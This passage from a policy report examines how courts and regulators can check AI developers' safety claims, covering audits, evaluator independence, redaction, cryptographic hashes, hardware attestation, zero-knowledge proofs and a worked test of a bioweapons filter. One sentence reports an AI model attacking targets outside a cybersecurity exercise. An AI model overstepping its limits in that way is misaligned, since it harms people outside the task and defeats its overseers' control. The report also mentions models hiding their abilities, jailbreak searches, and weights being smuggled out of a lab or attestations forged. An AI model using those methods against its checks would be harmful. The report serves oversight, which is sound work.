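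A developer can limit the first problem by publishing half of the questions and keeping the rest secret. If a later model scores 80% on the public half and 62% on an equally difficult secret half, it was probably trained on the public questions. The developer can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole test before running it. This is a short code computed from the test file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. An opposing expert who later receives the test in confidence can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody altered the questions after seeing the results. The fingerprint can't show whether the questions were good, so the expert still has to read them.

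For weapons tests, even a sample may be too dangerous to publish. The developer could instead publish a complete test on harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as growing a virus that does not infect people. Vetted specialists could then rerun the dangerous version in a secure setting. The public could check the method but would have to trust the specialists about the dangerous version's results. A judge should ask the specialists whether the harmless tasks were as difficult as the dangerous ones, since easier tasks would make weak testers look competent.

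## Outside auditors and evaluators

An outside auditor can see evidence that a developer keeps confidential and give an opinion that other people can rely on. Investors rely on auditors' opinions of a company's accounts without seeing its invoices. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which is how outsiders know that the private version expressed less certainty about how much AI had sped up the company's research.

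One good audit could also save many customers from testing the same model themselves. Brundage and colleagues expect investors, insurers and government buyers to use audits for this purpose, and they suggest an audit could help a developer in court. A judge might accept a good audit as evidence of reasonable care but need not treat it as conclusive. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most of the industry did without them. Likewise, passing a weak audit that every developer can pass is little evidence of reasonable care.

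### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. In January 2026, he and colleagues proposed an auditing scheme that staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write. All three organizations evaluate models for developers. In the scheme, verification means confirming a specific claim, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and evaluation means measuring or analyzing a model or the company that runs it. In an audit, outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify the developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

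OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for jailbreaks. An auditor could verify the hours from computing records, but deciding whether the search was good enough would take an evaluation, and two competent auditors might disagree.

The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Audits at higher levels take longer and cost more because the auditors check more claims directly.

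| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice; the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
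| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks enough to detect deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the developer is, so an AAL-2 audit could establish quite firmly that a company's safeguards are poor.

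METR's September evaluation of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, the model's developer, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). METR also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. If Anthropic had supplied a wrong score, METR could easily have missed it.

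Ruling out deception is much harder than catching mistakes. An auditor who relies only on records supplied by the developer can't tell whether the developer left some out. For example, to establish that a company had not secretly trained another model, the auditor would need an independent measure of what the company's computers had been used for.

### The access developers now grant

Outsiders used to do most of their testing on finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that developers use only internally. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors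 who have access to internal systems or staff over a period of time.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. But Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

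OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research and Transluce also published their own accounts.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
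| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site; a public report covering released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some |

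The assessors publish independently, but under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In its September principles for assessors, OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give software companies 90 days, because a published flaw helps attackers until someone repairs it. The same delay would have meant that METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 described an outdated model, because Anthropic released the successor ten weeks after METR published.

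Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a safety monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo would need the monitor's logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. The rule keeps mistaken remarks out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what employees can reveal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

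Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results. A reassuring public report from Transluce would therefore provide no evidence about the internal model. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive Transluce's full findings. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the organization can ask for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish a record of those decisions.

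OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to what he promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the program falls well short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short but welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

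### What Anthropic redacted

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows how much redaction can keep from readers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR had the right to disclose that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It had made the same kind of statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where it reported that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the text noted otherwise. Without these statements, readers could not have known which report was missing most of its best evidence.

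Anthropic had a legitimate reason to redact. But evidence of how a company is speeding up its research would often help a rival do the same, so assessments of this subject will tend to lose their most useful parts to redaction, even if the developer acts in good faith.

The terms of that assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The narrower categories for redaction that it announced in October might have left more evidence in the report, but that depends largely on how broadly Anthropic interprets "model architecture". A neutral referee bound to confidentiality could settle disputes over redactions without exposing the material to competitors.

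### Relying on evidence nobody else can see

How far a judge or regulator should trust an evaluator's approval depends on how often the evaluator would also approve a false claim. If q is the probability that the claim is true before the evaluation, a is the chance that the evaluator approves a true claim and b is the chance that it approves a false one, then:

P(claim is true | approval) = aq / (aq + b(1 − q))

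If a regulator thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, the value of an evaluator's approval depends on how often the evaluator approves false claims. An evaluator that approves 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones should raise the regulator's confidence from 50% to 83% when it approves a claim. If it approves 60% of false claims, because it has too little access or hesitates to offend the developer, confidence should rise only to 61%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI evaluators. A regulator could estimate them by giving evaluators models with planted faults, as researchers did when they trained models to hide their abilities.

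Hidden evidence is a bigger problem when the evaluator's conclusion depends on judgment than when the evaluator confirms a simple fact, such as the date of a test. In the November assessment, METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, so a regulator should treat METR's estimate as one informed opinion and not as a measurement.

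How much trust a finding deserves also depends on whether it favors the developer. METR judged that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold that the company said it had not reached. An evaluator that wanted to keep its access had little reason to invent that criticism, so the finding deserves more trust than an equally opaque endorsement would.

In an American court, a party that filed an evaluator's report as proof would probably face a hearsay objection, because nobody could question the people who wrote it. An expert witness may rely on such a report if specialists in the field reasonably would, but the other side can make the expert disclose the underlying facts during cross-examination. An expert who had seen only the redacted public version could not disclose them. The judge could order the developer to give the opposing expert the full version under a protective order, and could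 give the conclusion little weight if the developer refused. A regulator with the power to demand documents has even less reason to settle for the public version.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Neither METR nor Transluce accepts payment for these assessments. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyze data, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary when evaluators will see trade secrets, but a developer could misuse it to exclude a tough critic.

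The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research center also hosts some of those employees. The free model use it receives can be worth millions of dollars. METR also grew out of an organization funded by what is now Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR received another $10 million through a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. SE Gyges suspects that this money was always meant for METR but concedes that this is unproven.

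These ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor, but they haven't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. METR found the evidence in the February risk report inadequate, and it published that review alongside a second one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had changed. But in its reviews of both the February and August reports, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Neither case shows what METR would do if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use, or how Anthropic would respond.

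Outside evaluators depend on developers for access, and that is harder to change than depending on them for money. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. But the examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them. SE Gyges points out that Anthropic can end METR's access. However, METR can publish much of what it finds, while bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential.

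A developer that chooses its own evaluator may also shop around for one that will approve its claims. If three evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of approving a false claim, a developer that tries all three has a 49% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.8³). Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent this. A regulator could also require the developer to disclose every evaluator it had approached.

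People who understand frontier models often come from developers and may want to work for one later. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for moves between developers and auditors in either direction, and OpenAI's protocols include "cool off periods". Auditing organizations can have a similar conflict of interest if a developer might buy them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which may well make OpenAI's models safer but would not make Goodfire an independent auditor.

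### Financial auditing before and after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Accounting firms mostly policed each other at the time, and about a month after the collapse a rival firm's review approved Andersen's quality controls. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects listed companies' auditors and can punish them.

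| | Financial auditors before 2002 | Financial auditors since 2002 | AI evaluators now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires them | Often the managers they audit | A committee of independent directors | The developer |
| Other paid work for the client | Widely allowed | Many kinds banned | No general rule |
| Taking a job with the client | No waiting period in the statute | One year before certain senior jobs | A matter of contract |
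| Who checks their work | Other accounting firms | The PCAOB | No body with legal powers |

Investors routinely rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing the working papers behind it, but PCAOB inspectors can read those papers. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee resembles a company's audit committee in some respects, since it will receive Transluce's full report and can hear complaints about access. However, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee also hires the auditor.

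The 2002 reforms left one conflict of interest in place, because companies still pay their auditors. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors still found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits the inspectors reviewed. The inspectors choose some audits because they are risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for AI evaluators because nobody inspects their work.

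Liability also differs. If a company sells shares using false audited accounts, investors can sue the auditor, which must show that it investigated reasonably. Courts have been more reluctant to allow suits by people who merely read an auditor's report. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an auditor for carelessness, partly because such suits could make auditors liable to an unlimited number of strangers.

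An AI evaluator that carelessly approves a dangerous model mostly risks its reputation. Stricter liability would encourage care, but a nonprofit with a few dozen employees could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster. The threat of liability might also leave only large firms willing to do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established best practices. This would work only if someone other than the auditors and developers defined those practices.

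### Should audits be compulsory?

The Frontier Model Forum treats outside assessment as a complement to a developer's own testing. Outsiders can confirm results, check how robust they are, or supply expertise the developer lacks. This approach puts scarce experts where they are most useful, but it largely lets the developer choose the questions.

One objection to compulsory audits is that the methods are not ready. Accountants check a company's books against detailed standards that took decades to develop, but no comparable standards exist for deciding whether a model might deceive its users or whether its safeguards are strong enough. A law requiring audits now might make today's weak tests official and encourage auditors to fill in checklists. Brundage and colleagues support auditing but share this worry.

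Qualified auditors are also scarce. SE Gyges reports that METR told the press it had about 35 employees. Its November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and dealt mainly with one question. At that rate, examining ten questions at ten developers once a year would take nearly 60 people, more than METR's whole staff. That is still a small number for such a rich industry, so the shortage is a reason to introduce audits gradually, not to reject them permanently.

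The most serious objection is that audits can give false assurance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave their highest grade to many mortgage investments that later failed. The sellers of those investments paid for the ratings, and many buyers relied on the ratings instead of doing their own research. A certificate for a frontier model could mislead people in the same way, especially if they mistook an AAL-1 opinion about one system for a guarantee about the company.

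The least careful developers can opt out of a voluntary system. Developers that take part bear the cost and may publish embarrassing findings, while competitors make similar safety claims that no one checks. Brundage and colleagues warn that this would punish responsible companies and leave the public exposed to the others.

Lawmakers could begin by requiring only verification. An auditor can already confirm that a developer ran the tests it described on the version it released, and that it reported the failures along with the successes. METR did this kind of work when it caught the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February report. Lawmakers could wait to require judgments about whether the remaining risk is acceptable until evaluators have methods that reliably find faults researchers have planted in models.

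## What courts and regulators would need to check claims themselves

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a safeguard "blocks 99 percent of attempts" to get help with biological weapons. To check this without relying on the developer or an auditor it chose, the regulator would need the exact version of the safeguard described, a secure place to test it, test questions the developer has not seen, and staff who can interpret the results. Some of these resources exist, but they are scattered among companies, universities and small public institutes.

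### Keeping the evidence

In US civil cases, a company must preserve relevant electronic records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Before then, it can usually delete an old model and its filters. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice must keep their documentation for ten years, but they need not keep the models. Anthropic voluntarily promised in 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists, but the promise does not cover filters.

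Storing a model's weights is cheap. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which would cost about $600 a year at a typical cloud price of $25 per terabyte per month.

A regulator can use a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, to check the version of a model without storing the model, just as it can for a test file. The common SHA-256 standard produces a code of 64 characters, and nobody has published a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If the developer files the code on release day, an expert who receives the model two years later can recompute the code and check whether the two match.

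The developer's filing should include separate hashes for the weights, filters, system prompt and software. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a hash of the weights alone could not distinguish the public model from the one with relaxed safeguards. Matching hashes show that the expert has the version the developer filed, but they don't show that customers were using that version.

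Conversations are harder to keep because storing them puts users' privacy at risk. A developer could set aside a random sample each month, remove names and seal it until a judge orders access. But OpenAI's expert found in New York a rate of 1.2 copies per million conversations, so a sample would need about 83 million conversations to contain 100 copies. For harms that a regulator can specify in advance, the developer could search conversations before deleting them and keep only the counts. Those counts would not help an author who sues later over a book nobody had searched for.

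Searching the training data is easier. In 2024 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built an index of 5 trillion tokens that finds any phrase in a fraction of a second. The index uses about seven bytes per token, so one covering 20 trillion tokens would cost about $42,000 a year to store at the same price, or more on faster disks. If a law required developers to build such an index during training, they could answer most requests like the New York publishers' within days.

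### A room for testing

Researchers who use confidential US census records work in supervised rooms, and officials review their results before releasing them. Courts could use the same arrangement for models. Experts would send prompts, read token probabilities or train a copy further, and leave with only the approved results. OpenAI's inspection room in San Francisco had some of these features, but OpenAI, the defendant, ran it. Britain has public computing power, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Courts still lack a neutral room with its own staff and admission rules.

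The basic hardware is affordable. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that an Nvidia B200 chip has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. A server with eight of them could therefore hold a trillion weights at one byte each. At $5 per chip per hour, the server would cost about $29,000 a month. Serious tests of dangerous abilities can cost much more. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes UK AISI as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

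Developers worry that someone would steal the weights. Limiting how much data can leave the test room would make this much harder. At 100 megabytes a day, smuggling out two terabytes of weights would take 55 years. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic limits uploads from its own systems for this reason. They add that public-facing servers send out about a terabyte of tokens a day, so a thief could hide weights in ordinary-looking answers. A test room produces far less text, and its staff can read much of it.

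The objection is stronger against collecting several developers' weights in one government building, which would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Each model could instead stay on its developer's machines, but then the tester would need proof that those machines are running the right model.

### Proof from the hardware

Some processors can supply this proof. They have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt its memory so that the operating system cannot read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains remote attestation, in which the processor signs a report on the software it has loaded, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A tester elsewhere can check the signature and compare the software's hash with the one on file.

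*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to design tests for parties that do not trust each other. The developer sends an encrypted model into the sealed area and the auditor sends encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the questions and the test code to the score.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The difference arose mostly because the sealed area ran on general-purpose processors. The sealing itself roughly doubled the cost. They also had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip. A signed score for a compressed model may therefore be inaccurate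 for the original.

Newer chips avoid most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found that sealing slowed B200 chips by 1–3% when answering prompts and 10–13% during training, although the slowdown reached 30–40% with badly configured software. They measured only speed and assumed that sealing was secure.

Security is the weak point, because the developer whose claim is in doubt may control the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract its secret keys and forge attestations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls research on tamper-proofing essential, and adds that a report from one chip may reveal too little about a model that runs on many. A court could reduce the risk of tampering by keeping the machine where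 the developer's staff cannot reach it unsupervised.

### Proof from mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, a code that, like a hash, ties it to one set of weights. It then runs the model and computes a proof that these weights produced a given answer from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights, and a false proof would almost certainly fail.

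In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) bundled zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with a given hash had achieved a stated score. Their method also lets a customer challenge a later answer, and the developer must then prove that the same weights produced it. They demonstrated the method only on small models.

Proofs are slow because the developer must account for every intermediate number in the calculation, using exact arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). Proof methods are improving quickly, though. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec,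 2026) puts the prototype's overhead at 70 to 95 times what running the model requires.

Solberg's *Sable* (2026), which describes a rival system, notes that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default and does not cover random sampling. Sable covers a whole reply, including the sampling. On a model with 32 billion weights, it proves a 4,096-token request in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving the answers to a 10,000-question test would cost about $640 and occupy one chip for 11 days. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights, so two such tests would be enough to reveal those of a closed model. Solberg recommends it for auditing open-weight models.

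Another limit is that these systems prove that answers came from a version of the model rewritten to use whole numbers. Sable's version had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Unless the developer also serves the rewritten version to customers, the proof covers a model that is similar to its product but not the same.

Faster methods give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the developer commit to every intermediate value, then reveal the values along one path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-weight model, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. This spot check can miss a change elsewhere in the network, so a regulator would need to repeat it.

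| Method | Measured overhead | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation (Asad and Grunseid) | 1–3% for answering prompts | Someone with access to the machine may forge it |
| FlashProve (Pogorelec) | 70 to 95 times | Checks one token by default |
| Sable (Solberg) | 41 to 50 times | Repeated proofs reveal the weights |
| Spot checks (*Towards Verifiable AI*) | Milliseconds per proof | A single check can miss a change |

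For most disputes, attestation on a machine controlled by a neutral party is the practical choice today. Full proofs make sense for a few disputed answers or for a small test of an open-weight model. Neither method can show that the test was a good one, because a developer could prove that its safeguard blocked 99% of attempts even if every attempt was easy to block.

### Secret questions and reference models

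A neutral body could hold test questions that developers have never seen. It would have to run them in a test room or on sealed hardware, because questions sent to a company's chatbot would end up in the company's logs. It would also have to keep writing new ones in case some leaked.

Who funds a benchmark also matters. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark by Epoch AI, and had access to many of its problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn of this until December 2024. Epoch responded by withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI.

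Courts also need models with public training data, such as OLMo 2, because researchers can check their methods against what those models were trained on. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models are generally ill-suited to reliable scientific inference because outsiders know too little about how developers built and deployed them.

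A neutral body could go further and train reference models for testing experts' methods. It might write 2,000 news articles, put half of them in the training data, some once and some a hundred times, and keep the other half out. Before testifying about memorization, an expert would try their method on these models. The judge would then know how often the method flags articles that weren't in the training data and how often it misses articles that were. Small reference models are fairly cheap to train, but error rates measured on them may not hold for a frontier model, and training a reference model of that size would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

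### Error rates in forensic science

Crime laboratories faced the same demand for error rates a decade ago. Examiners had long told juries that fingerprint and bullet comparisons were practically infallible. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists advising the White House, concluded that only measured error rates could establish whether such methods were valid, no matter how experienced the examiner was.

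The council wanted "black-box" studies, in which researchers give many examiners samples of known origin and count the mistakes. An FBI study of fingerprints found one false match in 604 comparisons, though allowing for chance, the rate could have been as high as one in 306. In another laboratory's study, the rate could have been as high as one in 18. The council found only one properly designed study of firearms, which reported about one false match in 66. It found no adequate support for bite-mark comparison.

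Black-box studies suit language models well because researchers do not need to know how the examiner or the model reached its answer. These studies would work equally well for AI evaluators.

The report had less effect on courts than its authors wanted. The Justice Department declined to follow its recommendations on testimony, and many judges kept admitting firearms comparisons, though some limited what examiners could say. Prosecutors who used the evidence had little reason to welcome a standard that might exclude it. AI developers would likewise have little reason to adopt error rates voluntarily.

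The government created the post of Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales in 2007, but the regulator could not enforce standards until Parliament passed an act in 2021. A binding code, in force since October 2023, requires laboratories to validate their methods. The regulator can investigate laboratories and order them to stop work, and courts may take a breach of the code into account. A similar code for AI evaluations would give judges a standard for assessing tests without forcing them to exclude every test that departed from it.

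### Staff, money and legal authority

AISI has the strongest technical capability of the public institutes. Its annual budget was about £66 million in 2025. DSIT, the British government department that runs it, reports that AISI has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. But AISI relies on those agreements for access and has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

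Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much weaker. Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), $1.85 billion last year. Only $10 million of that was for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP, a think tank, counts part of a loan as well and estimates that CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026. It thinks even a limited version of the center would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, put the figure near $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced the bill in June.

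The center's director resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The government has since renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described it as "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and no longer published its research.

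The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack, including the power to demand access to a model, but Britain has more technical experience. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and many worked on other parts of the AI Act. It planned to spend about €9 million on outside contractors to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models.

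Capture is a serious objection to relying on any of these bodies, since politicians or industry may influence them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the American center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and AISI lists former leaders of teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its senior staff.

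AISI has nevertheless published findings that embarrassed developers, such as its report that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside a cybersecurity exercise. AISI could not do such work if it excluded everyone with industry experience. Lawmakers could instead give an institute's director a fixed term, limit moves between the institute and the companies it tests, and require it to publish its results on a set schedule, so that people would notice if a report were missing.

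Judges need technical help too. A US federal judge can appoint a technical adviser to explain the subject, but the adviser doesn't give evidence as a neutral expert would. Europe's Unified Patent Court can seat technically trained judges alongside legally trained ones. An adviser who speaks to a judge in private could sway the judge with an argument the parties never hear, so the adviser should put any important explanation in writing and let both sides respond.

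### One claim from filing to finding

The safeguard claim shows how these parts would fit together. The developer files its claim with hashes of the weights, filters and system prompt, and keeps sealed copies of all three. It defines an attempt as one message asking for help with a known biological weapon, including messages that use jailbreaks. Its evidence is a test in which 100 of 10,000 attempts got past the safeguards.

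The regulator's staff load that copy onto a machine in a secure room, check the hashes and run 2,000 attempts that the developer has never seen. A scoring model marks 66 answers as harmful. Specialists read all 66 and reject six as false alarms. They also read 500 of the answers marked harmless and find no mistakes, so probably fewer than 0.6% of all the answers marked harmless are in fact harmful.

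The safeguard therefore let through at least 60 of the 2,000 attempts, or 3%. If only the 60 confirmed failures are counted, the 95% interval for the share blocked is 96.3% to 97.7%, which excludes 99%. The developer may object that the secret attempts were unrealistically difficult, and its expert should be able to read them in confidence and explain why. The regulator may learn that the developer had trained its filter on the same jailbreaks it used in its own test, which would explain the better score.

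A careful finding would be that the filed version blocked about 97% of unseen attempts of a specified kind, and that the evidence does not support a figure of 99%. In a lawsuit over an injury, the plaintiff would also need logs showing that the product used this version on the day in question. In an FTC case over the advertising, the agency would ask whether the developer's own test had been an adequate basis for the claim at the time.

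A regulator can't tell whether a safeguard is good enough from the percentage of attempts it blocks alone. If attempts succeed independently, someone who makes 50 of them has a 39% chance of getting through at least once when the safeguard blocks 99%, and a 78% chance when it blocks 97%. The regulator should therefore also have a red team measure how long a determined attacker needs to get through.

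Staff would account for most of the cost. Over six weeks, four specialists at $5,000 a week each would cost $120,000, and the server would cost about $40,000. A total of about $160,000 is modest for checking a claim about biological weapons, but a regulator could not spend that much on every sentence in a system card. It would have to prioritize claims that affect whether people can use a model, and spot-check others at random so that developers could not predict which ones it would skip.

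The developer could also change the filter during those six weeks. This matters less to a court, which usually needs to know how an earlier version behaved. For a regulator, Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's decision-making, with automated monitoring of things that change quickly. Once the regulator has built the secret test, it can rerun the test on each new filter within hours and call the specialists back only if the result gets worse.
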